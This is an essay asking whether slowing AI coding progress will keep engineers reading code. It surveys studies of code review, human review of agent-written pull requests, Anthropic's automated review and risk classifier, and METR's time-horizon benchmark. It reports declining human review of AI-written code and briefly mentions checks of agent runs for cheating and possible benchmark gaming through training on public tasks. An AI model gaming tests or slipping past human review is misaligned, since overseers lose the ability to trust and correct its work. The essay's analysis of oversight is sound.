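# Will AI coding progress slow soon enough to keep engineers reading code?

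## What is code reading for, and what does the question ask?

Source code is the text of a computer program, written in a language such as Python or TypeScript that people can read and a machine can run. Software developers spend more of their time reading code than writing it, with reading taking between 58% and 70% according to Oliveira, Santos and colleagues (2024). They read to find out where a new feature belongs, to trace a fault, or to check a colleague's change before it joins the shared program. This last task is called code review, and some companies require it for every change.

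Until recently, people wrote nearly all the code that other people read. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have changed that. These AI systems take a task, then edit files, run programs and correct their own work until they judge the task done. An agent can write a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph, as Osmani observes in *Agentic Code Review* (2026), and people read no faster than before. Some engineers therefore expect people to stop reading code. A common reply is that AI progress will slow down first. Whether a slowdown would keep people reading depends on why teams read code and on what else, besides better agents, would have to be true before they could stop.

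### One change, from request to release

MIT's *Code Review* (2026), a course reading for student programmers, includes a short function that takes a date and returns its position in the year. The function correctly returns 40 for 9 February 2019, but it ignores leap years, so it returns 60 instead of 61 for 1 March 2024.

Suppose an engineer fixes this by hand. The engineer first reads the function, then every other part of the program that uses it, because some of that code may have been compensating for the wrong answer. Next, the engineer opens a branch, a parallel copy of the program where edits don't affect the live version, and adds a second function that checks whether a year is a leap year. The version-tracking software shows the change as a diff, a list of the lines added and removed, which the engineer reads for mistakes. The engineer then opens a pull request, which proposes the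 change to the rest of the team and holds it for checking. Automated tests run on, say, 2016 and 2017, and both come out right.

A colleague then reads the diff. One line of the leap-year function in MIT's exercise rejects every four-digit year ending in 00. That is correct for 1900 but wrong for 2000, which was a leap year because it is divisible by 400. No test covered 2000, so the bug will remain unless someone who knows the calendar reads the line. The colleague leaves a comment, the engineer corrects the code, and the colleague reads the new version and approves it. The engineer merges the change, which means accepting it into the shared program, and it goes out with the next release. Months later, someone investigating a different date problem will open the file and read the code again.

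Most real reviews are about this size. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed about nine million reviewed changes at Google. The median change modified 24 lines and had one reviewer, and more than 80% of changes needed at most one round of corrections.

With an agent, the engineer types a sentence asking for correct leap years. The agent then works through a loop that Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. It searches the files, edits them, runs the tests, and repeats the loop if something fails. The agent does the early reading, so the first code a person might look at is the finished pull request.

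A team's settings determine whether anyone must look at the code before it is merged. On GitHub, a site where many teams keep their code, a team can require a set number of approvals before a merge. If Copilot, GitHub's own agent, wrote the code, approval from the person who requested the work does not count towards that number, and another reviewer has to approve it, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. But GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that administrators can let an AI system's approval count towards the required number in place of a person's. This option is off by default.

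Approving a change never proved that the reviewer had read it. The programmer Kent Beck admits he has approved colleagues' changes that he didn't have time to understand. His *Party of One for Code Review!* describes pull requests that sat for days while reviewers skimmed.

### What people get from reading

Code review began as a way to find bugs. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM published a formal inspection method that used a moderator, a reader, a recorder and checklists. According to Beck, few teams had the patience for it, and the looser habit of asking a colleague to take a look spread instead.

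The best-known evidence on what this looser kind of review achieves comes from Microsoft. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird observed and interviewed 17 developers, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects was the programmers' most common first reason for reviewing, given by 44%. But only 78 of the comments (14%) were about defects, which ranked fourth among the nine categories. Most of these pointed out small logic errors, such as a wrong condition, and five concerned security. The largest category, at 29%, was improvements to code that wasn't wrong, such as following better practices, making it easier to read or deleting unused lines. Questions and answers about the purpose of a change came second.

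The 14% is the share of review comments that were about bugs, so it doesn't measure how many bugs reviewers missed. A reviewer who caught every bug and made six comments about tidiness for each one would also score 14%. The Microsoft count is therefore consistent with research, cited in MIT's course reading, suggesting that review can find 70 to 90% of defects. The sample also included only discussions with at least two comments, so it left out any bug that the author fixed without replying.

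The interviews are better evidence that code review is weak at catching bugs. Some of Bacchelli and Bird's interviewees complained that reviewers focus on formatting because it is easy, and others admitted to checking only for obvious bugs when the code was not their own. The main difficulty was understanding the code. In the survey, 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper. Programmers also rated finding defects as the aim of review that requires the most understanding of the change. Catching bugs is therefore hard to separate from knowing the program, because the people who find the subtle faults are the ones who have been reading that code for a while.

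*The Code Nobody Reads* (Osmani, 2026) describes the other 86% of the comments as teaching, shared context, better approaches and team norms. That description is generous, since the biggest group was tidying and only 12 comments were plainly about passing on knowledge. However, counting comments misses what colleagues learn from reading a change without commenting on it. The employee who introduced code review at Google told Sadowski and colleagues that the main point was to make developers write code that others could understand, and that finding bugs was welcome but secondary. When the researchers asked 44 Google engineers about a recent review, only two reported that the comments had found a bug, but all 44 considered code review at the company valuable.

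Agents add a purpose that hardly existed before. A human author knows why a change looks the way it does, and a reviewer can ask. An agent's reasoning usually disappears once the diff exists, Osmani points out, so the reader has to work out the intention from the code. One developer in an online discussion described being "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Beck, who now works alone with an agent, keeps two reasons for review: to check that the change does what the request asked, and to check that the program's structure has not become too tangled for either a person or an agent to modify. (A vendor of automated review sponsored that post.)

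In *The End of Code Review*, Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues that agents can already serve all the old purposes more cheaply than people can. He includes even the spread of knowledge, because an agent can explain any file on demand. He relies on other people's results and reports no new experiment. He also doesn't address the fact that an explanation on demand reaches only the person who thinks to ask for it, whereas a reviewer learns things about the program without looking for them.

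Code review is a small part of the reading engineers do. Sadowski and colleagues found that Google's developers spent a median of 2.6 hours a week on it, under 7% of a forty-hour week. Oliveira and colleagues report that reading of every kind takes 58% to 70% of developers' time, so a team could abolish review and its engineers would still spend most of the day reading code.

### Levels of delegation

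In January 2026 the entrepreneur Dan Shapiro proposed a scale for how much of its work a team hands over to AI, modelled on the levels of driving automation that American regulators use for cars. In *The Five Levels*, he reports having watched dozens of companies move up the scale. Despite the title, it has six levels, because the numbering starts at zero. The names below follow the programmer Simon Willison's summary, also titled *The Five Levels* (Willison 2026), which describes talking to a team at the top level.

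| Level | Name | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spicy autocomplete | Writes the code, accepting or pasting in short suggestions |
| 1 | Coding intern | Hands over unimportant pieces and reviews them in full |
| 2 | Junior developer | Works alongside the model and reviews every line |
| 3 | Developer | Reviews code full time while AI generates most of it |
| 4 | Engineering team | Works on specifications and plans; agents do the rest |
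| 5 | Dark software factory | Designs the system that builds and tests; never looks at the code |

Level 5 takes its name from a robot factory in Japan that runs with the lights off. It is rare, but one example is the AI team at StrongDM, a company whose software manages user permissions. The team forbids people to write or review code, as Willison reports in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (2026).

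The forecast concerns full delegation (level 5), in which no person routinely reads the code, before or after it ships. A team that merges changes unread but opens the files whenever something breaks has given up review but has not reached full delegation. Neither has a team that follows Monperrus, who would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. Under full delegation, people may still write the specifications, try out the product and answer for what ships. Osmani similarly distinguishes reading every line, which is disappearing for much code, from having a person who owns the decision to release, which Osmani expects to last.

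### What the forecast assumes

Reading is worth an engineer's time as long as the failures it prevents and the understanding it brings are worth more than the hours it takes. Osmani ties the pace of change to two costs: that of checking work nobody has read, and that of undoing a failure the checks miss. Both vary enormously. A prototype with a dozen users and a payments system could reach the point of full delegation many years apart, or the payments system might never reach it. The forecast that engineers in general will stop reading therefore needs several things to hold at once:

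1. The agents' coding ability keeps rising.
2. The rise carries over from tests of ability to real code, including old, large and poorly documented programs.
3. Other checks, such as automated tests and automated review, catch enough of the faults that remain.
4. Nothing else obliges people to read, whether a law, a contract, or a need to understand the program that only reading can meet.

Each of the four premises can fail even if the others hold. If each hypothetically had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold would be only about 41%.

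"The gains will slow in time" is an objection to only the first of the four premises. Somebody could reject it completely, expect agents to improve for decades, and still think that engineers will go on reading regulated code because a named person has to answer for it. The objection could also be true and make little difference. In *The Five Levels Are Gated by Verification, Not Intelligence*, the developer James Phoenix argues that a team's level depends mainly on how easily and reliably its own tests and tools can show an agent its mistakes. Phoenix reports working at level 4 on a well-tested codebase and dropping to level 2 on a client's old one, in the same week and with the same model. This is one practitioner's experience, and Phoenix sells a book on building such systems. But if it is typical, some teams could stop reading code just by building better checks for the agents they already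 have, and a slowdown would come too late to matter for them.

"Soon enough" compares two dates: when progress slows and when reading code stops being worth the time. "Slow" could mean that progress continues at a lower rate, or that it reaches a plateau, where the rate of improvement falls to near zero and stays there. Suppose, for illustration, that reading a certain kind of code stops being worthwhile once agents make a tenth as many serious mistakes as they do now. If mistakes halve every six months, that point is about 20 months away. If they halve every year, it is about 40 months away, so the slower rate keeps reading worthwhile for another 20 months. Better agents alone will eventually bring us to that point unless progress plateaus first.

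## How much agent-written code do engineers still read?

About half of the developers in a recent survey said they carefully review most or all of the code their agents write. These answers are hard to check against behaviour, because the software that tracks a program's changes records approvals and comments but not reading. An engineer can approve a change without opening it, or read every line without leaving a record. The records also cover only code review, so they provide little information about how often engineers open agent-written files for other reasons, such as tracing a fault.

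### What engineers say they do

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports answers collected from 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of these users, 52% said they carefully review most or all of the code their agents write. When asked how, 63% said they compare the output with the requirements, 56% inspect diffs, and 53% try to understand the approach behind a change. Fewer rely on automated tests (38%), another developer (21%) or another AI tool (12%).

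However, 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the code agents generate. This group and the 52% who carefully review most of the code add up to 121%, so at least a fifth of respondents must be in both. They may be close to their limit, since 59% of the sample found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written. Half require an additional human review for high-risk changes, which is one way to ration attention.

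These percentages may not hold for the profession as a whole. The researchers recruited through social media, mostly LinkedIn, and a paid survey panel. Nearly two-thirds of the respondents live in the United States, and only 53% work as software developers or engineers. The researchers also discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished implausibly fast. The 56% may also miss some people who read code, since someone who reads the finished files in an editor might not tick the box for diffs.

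The same survey shows that people who review code carefully can still approve an agent's requests without reading them. Agents may ask for permission to run a command or open a file as they work. Among respondents who carefully review most or all of the code, 61% often approve at least one kind of request without looking closely. The figure for everyone else is 67%, and the difference could be due to chance. Anthropic has begun to replace these requests with an automated check. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in the company's own testing the check caught more dangerous commands than people did. A company gives up little by automating approvals that people already give without reading, and the same reasoning could apply to pull requests.

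Reviewers say they are harder on agents than on colleagues. For *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. 53% started with high or very high trust that human-written code was correct, compared with 16% for AI-written code. If they ran out of time while part of a change was still uncertain, 19% would block a colleague's pull request and 44% would block an AI's. For AI-written changes, 55% most often approve after reasoning through the critical cases themselves, compared with 29% for human-written ones. A colleague's track record normally saves a reviewer some of that work, but an agent's pull request comes with no such record.

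The people in these accounts believe they read agent-written code more closely than human code, but their behaviour may differ. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept small revisions labelled as human or AI work. The label had no detectable effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Wariness towards AI may therefore do little to help a reviewer who can't follow the code.

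### What public repositories record

Human review of agents' work has become more common in public GitHub projects. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), Agarwal, Miller and colleagues collected the full pull-request histories of 2,860 projects that use agents. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the steady rate of about 14% for pull requests written by people. The median agent pull request took roughly 20 minutes to merge in May 2025 and two to three hours by early 2026, compared with about eight hours for those written by people.

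The projects seem to have chosen which changes to leave unreviewed. Those that merged some changes without review did so for 69% of the agents' changes to tests, but only 25% of their bug fixes.

In this analysis, a pull request counts as reviewed if any person took part in its review thread, including the developer who gave the agent the task. The amount of independent review in the data depends on whether that developer is treated as a reviewer or as the author. The table shows who took part, averaged across projects over the whole period. Its rates of unreviewed pull requests are higher than February's because the average includes the early months and gives small projects the same weight as large ones.

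| People in the review thread | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code depends on who counts as its author. If the agent is the author, a review by the developer who invoked it counts as independent, and 65.5% of agent pull requests had an independent reviewer, compared with 48% of human ones. If the agent is only a tool, that developer is checking their own work, and the share for agent pull requests drops to 25.4%. Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible.

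Whether to count a requester's review depends on the purpose of the review. A requester who didn't write the code can spot a wrong condition in it as well as a colleague could. But if the request rested on a misunderstanding, the requester will probably miss it, and nobody else on the team learns about the change. GitHub treats the requester as an author by not counting their approval of Copilot's work. The forecast about full delegation should use the more generous count, which includes requesters, because a requester who reads the code is still a person reading it. Even so, taking part in a thread may not involve much reading. Rahman and colleagues cite repository research in which the people in these threads were often steering the agent rather than inspecting its code.

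*Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of individual reviewers by Yu, Jia and colleagues, seems to show the opposite trend. The researchers followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests on GitHub between January and July 2025. People approved 28% of the time in the first tenth of their reviews and 42% in the last tenth. Over the same span, the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over those months, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient with everyone.

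Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that people look less carefully after a run of good changes. But they did not measure the code's quality, and agents that made fewer mistakes would also have earned more approvals and fewer comments. Better agents should have raised everyone's approvals as the months passed, yet a reviewer's experience with agents predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which counts against that alternative. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same reviewers, examined the wording of about 10,000 comments and found that late comments were as specific and as likely to ask for action as early ones. That result would fit reviewers having learned where to look at least as well as it would fit habituation.

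The trend Agarwal and colleagues found is compatible with the one in *Habituation at the Gate*, though they present the two as opposites. Agarwal's team counted how many pull requests got any human attention, while Yu's team measured what regular reviewers did with the pull requests they opened. People could be looking at a larger share of agents' work but examining each piece less closely. The periods the two teams studied also overlap by only about three months.

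### A company that ordered a doubling

Researchers rarely get access to private companies' code review records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by He, Agarwal and colleagues, uses such records from a mid-sized software company, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The company paid for AI tools without usage limits, and by April 2026 it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

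To estimate what AI contributed, they compared each developer's monthly output before and after that person started using the tools. They then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. This removes effects shared by everyone, such as holidays or pressure from the target itself. It can't rule out other influences, because developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools.

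The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute a rise of about 1.5-fold to individual developers' use of AI. The rest was a rise across all developers at the same time in early 2026, and the data can't show how much of it was due to AI. Splitting work into smaller pieces does not explain the increase, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

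The total number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. Each reviewer's load therefore doubled, and review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review | 19% | 84% |

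The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention and to have simply approved the rest. Someone who comments has presumably read at least part of the change, so by the end a colleague had read at least part of 21% to 68% of pull requests. The share could be higher if people also read code without leaving a record. Within that range, the true figure depends on how many silent approvers read the code. Some will have read it and found nothing to add, and others, like Beck, will have approved code they had no time to understand.

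Human review at the company declined because there was more code of every kind to check, not because reviewers gave AI-written code less scrutiny. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-authored were no less likely to get a human review, and they drew about 9% more comments.

The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change, one sign of faults slipping through, stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence only against a sudden drop in quality, according to He and colleagues. A team reverts only the faults it notices, and a program can become harder to maintain without anyone reverting anything. The setting was also unusually favourable. In the company's older repositories, AI's effect on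 output was small and statistically uncertain. Still, about a third of pull requests had no human review by the end of the period, and these crude measures of quality had not worsened, which modestly supports the view that engineers will read less code.

### Merging without a person

Some teams now officially allow code to be merged without human review. Atomic Object's *Here’s What I’m Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review* describes a client team where an AI tool's approval is now enough to merge a change. The developer who wrote it enjoyed reviewing as a way to learn unfamiliar parts of the system, and is a little sad about the policy.

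Anthropic's *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, Osmani and a third author, 2026) reports that Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's own code. It also reports that daily changes to the large repository Anthropic's other engineers share rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. Hiring can't explain a twelvefold rise in four months, so the number of changes per engineer must have grown steeply.

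Other figures for Anthropic measure slightly different things. *The 80% Threshold* (2026), a blog post from June, used an earlier company figure of 80% for code written by AI. The publisher O'Reilly has since given 90% for the whole company, the same as the figure for Claude Code alone. The difference between 80% and 90% could reflect a few months' growth. Willison's *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026), a July conversation with the team, gives a third figure. It reports that 65% of the team's product-engineering pull requests come through Claude Tag, a tool that takes requests in the chat program Slack, so the figure leaves out code that engineers produce with Claude in other ways. None of these percentages measures how much of the code a person read.

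Wang and co-authors say that the team "did move most of the reading to machines". Before a pull request exists, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reads the diff. Once it is open, more tests run, several agents look for bugs while others vote on whether each finding is real, and a separate review covers security. A classifier then sorts the change by risk and determines whether it needs approval from two people, one or none. Changes to some parts of the codebase always need a person's approval, whatever the other checks find. After the change is merged, Anthropic's employees use the new version before customers do, and the team can quickly switch off a feature that causes problems.

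The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, and that person can be the author. People still decide on the riskier changes, but some changes reach the product without anyone's approval, and nobody is required to read them.

Anthropic's policy on human approval has changed quickly. When the company launched its automated reviewer, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* said the tool would not approve pull requests because that was "still a human call". The same post suggests that human review was already thin, since only 16% of the company's pull requests received substantive comments before the tool. With it, 54% did. By October, the classifier could let a change through without human approval. Kobie (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* that in November the company released test versions of tools that let customers'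 agents approve changes too, with a warning that they may miss bugs and security flaws. Agents also do more of the work that follows a review. In *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, Osmani (2026) describes a reviewer finding a problem and an agent fixing it before the author gets back to the pull request.

Anthropic's training material for customers is more cautious. Anthropic's *ai in the pr review loop* describes a setup in which the AI's findings neither approve nor block a change, and a code owner (a person or team with named responsibility for particular files) must still approve it.

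The team offers its record from June to September as evidence that code can safely go unread. Merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that the team later reverted fell by more than 40%. If the volume had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would still have reverted 20% more changes in total, because twice the volume at 60% of the old rate is 1.2 times as many. The share would also fall if many of the additional changes were small and safe. Anthropic sells both the agent that writes the code and the one that reviews it, so it gains if other companies decide that people can read less. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) objects that every automated reviewer in the process is the same company's model, which could share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code.

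Reverts also don't measure how well the team still understands the program. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. Few people could ever keep one for a large program, but reading each other's changes was one way a team limited the gaps in its understanding.

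## How fast are AI coding capabilities improving?

The length of software task that AI models can complete has been doubling about every 3.6 months, with no sign of a plateau as of November 2026. The figure comes from METR, a research nonprofit whose "time horizon" is the best-known measure of this progress. The growth rate is fairly well established, at least for tasks that a program can score, but the estimate of any one model's horizon could easily be off by a factor of two.

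### How METR measures a time horizon

METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and making a tool for testing trades run about 30 times faster takes eight hours. A program scores every result.

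The researchers then timed people on the tasks, in more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. If nobody tried the task or succeeded at it, a researcher or outside expert estimated its length.

Next, each model attempts every task several times, working as an agent with tools. Staff check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task:

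P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

P(success) is the predicted chance that the model completes a task, and t is how long the task takes a human. h is the model's 50% time horizon, and the slope b sets how sharply the predicted chance falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure finds the h and b that best match the model's record of passes and failures. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel out and the predicted chance is one half, which is why h is called the 50% time horizon.

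For example, a model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 has a predicted chance of 1 / (1 + exp(−1.2)), or about 77%, of completing a 15-minute task, which is two doublings shorter than the horizon. For a four-hour task, two doublings longer, the chance is about 23%. It reaches 80% on tasks of about 12 minutes, consistent with Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons are roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

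The horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, though it is often misread as the time an agent can work on its own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. An agent's success rate also varies among tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean it has a 50% chance on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5, with an estimated horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of around that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

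The hours measure how long a task takes a professional who is new to the code. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors problems from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it. An hour on this scale could therefore be 3 to 12 minutes of work for an engineer who knows the code well.

### From seven months to 3.6

In the March 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues tested 13 leading models released since 2019. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Horizons grew nearly exponentially, doubling about every seven months, though growth seemed to have sped up in 2024.

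METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the set to 228 tasks. It added 73, removed 15 that were confusing, badly scored or easy to cheat on, and revised 53 others. The number of tasks estimated to take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time was 131 days, or a little over four months.

The new tasks caused part of that drop, since the old ones gave 165 days for largely the same models. The revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

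This set also soon became too easy to measure the leading models reliably. In May 2026 METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The update of 20 November added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report a doubling time of 3.6 months in that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Publicly available models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, but they did worse on tasks that call for judgment.

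| Version | Task set | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 tasks, up to about 30 hours long | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 | 228 tasks, with more than twice as many of 8 hours or longer | 4.3 months (since 2023) | 6.9-fold |
| November 2026 | Much longer and more open-ended tasks added | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The doubling time in these figures depends heavily on where the trend starts. In the January revision it was 196 days starting from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. The falling numbers are good evidence that growth sped up at some point after 2023, but they leave open whether it sped up again in 2026. November's 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is inside the January uncertainty range of 107 to 161 days for the trend since 2023. Compared with the 89-day trend since 2024, it could even be a slowdown. In either case,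 the horizon is still growing about tenfold a year, which is far from a plateau.

### Why the horizons are uncertain

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. By early 2026 it was running out of them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counted 19 software engineering tasks in METR's set with estimated lengths above eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that February, solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

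The lengths of the longest tasks are also the least reliable. METR had successfully timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other lengths were estimates. Adding long tasks does narrow the range of a model's results. The January revision lowered the top of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work, more than all the timed attempts in the original paper combined.

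With so little data at the top of the scale, choices in the analysis have large effects. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had raised recent models' horizons, which fell by up to 20% as a result. It then examined what other reasonable choices would do:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Drawing a different sample of similar tasks | Often a factor of two in either direction |
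| Leaving out the tasks that are public | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for others |
| Fitting a different curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Correcting for errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |
| Treating every task over 8 hours as 8 hours long | 10–15% lower |

The choice of curve matters because a model can get a longer horizon by failing easy tasks. When METR changed Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Opus 4.6 had occasionally failed trivial tasks, and fitting those failures makes the curve fall more gradually, so it reaches 50% success at a longer task length.

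Errors in task lengths also push the estimates up. The tasks listed as longest will tend to be those whose length was overestimated, so a model that solves them gets too much credit. According to METR's analysis, 80% of timed attempts are within about three times the task's true length, and 80% of length estimates are within four times.

The effect of the public tasks raises a suspicion of cheating. *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, pointed out that the best models' horizons in 2025 were between one and four hours, a range with just 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could improve its score by training on similar problems, even unintentionally. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on any of the public tasks. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of research-engineering problems, and Opus 4.6 also does well on similar problems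 elsewhere. METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can change a result. That is a plausible answer to the suspicion of cheating, but it supports the critique's point about the small sample.

### Why the doubling time is sturdier

Many of these errors have little effect on the doubling time. If METR had overestimated the length of every task by 50%, every model's horizon would be 50% too high, but the doubling time would be the same. Only errors that are proportionally larger or smaller for longer tasks can change the trend.

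Some of the corrections in the table lower the newest models' horizons more than those of older ones, but the trend covers such a large range that the effect on it is modest. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and going from there to Opus 4.6's 12 hours takes about seven and a half doublings. Cutting the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 30% and leaving GPT-4's alone would remove about half a doubling.

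*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous author, supports this. It allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans, including failed attempts and tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves changed much more. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

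METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler could not test. METR would then have underestimated how long those tasks take a typical professional. Recent models' time horizons would therefore be too low, and true growth would be faster than measured.

### Does each doubling mean the same thing?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which better predicted the models' results on tasks left out of the fitting.

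The relationship is close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are not much harder for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and their result concerns how much improvement in the models that growth represents.

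GPT-4o, from 2024, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, so later models had the easy, flat stretch to cross. That may partly explain why the doubling time since 2024 was only 89 days in the January revision. If so, November's doubling time of 3.6 months looks less like a slowdown.

The flat stretch can't explain the growth during 2025, because all of that growth took place above it. In METR's January estimates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had a horizon of 320 minutes. That is about 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. The calculation is rough, since it uses only two models and the range for Opus 4.5 is 170 to 729 minutes, but it agrees well with the November figure.

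Gregory Lewis (2026) makes a more general objection in *General capability*. He argues that to say AI progress is speeding up or stalling, we need a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one degree Celsius always means the same difference in temperature. No such scale exists for AI capability. A benchmark can usually show which of two models is better, but a small increase in score could reflect a large increase in ability, or the reverse.

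Measuring tasks in hours of human time doesn't solve this problem. An hour is always the same length, but going from 10 hours to 20 may not take the same improvement as going from 1 to 2. METR shows that an exponential trend fits the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. This supports an exponential trend in hours, but it doesn't show that each doubling is an equal step in ability.

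Lewis's objection weakens a forecast about reading code less than it weakens claims about intelligence in general. A team deciding whether to read an agent's work needs to know which tasks the agent can do and how often it fails, not how much more capable it has become in the abstract. If horizons keep doubling, agents will become able to do longer tasks at the predicted pace, however large a step in capability each doubling represents. The objection matters more for anyone who sees scores level off on one benchmark and concludes that progress has stopped.

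The past trend also doesn't rule out a later plateau, because a curve that eventually flattens looks exponential early on. METR has not fitted such a curve because it has seen no slowdown, and without a slowdown, tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

### Does another measure agree?

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, looked for acceleration in four measures of AI capability. The first two were METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. The third was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, and the fourth was based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

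For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a certain date and compared their predictions with the results of the next six months. It then moved the date forward and repeated the test. This is stricter than checking how well a curve fits past data, because a flexible curve can fit closely and still predict badly.

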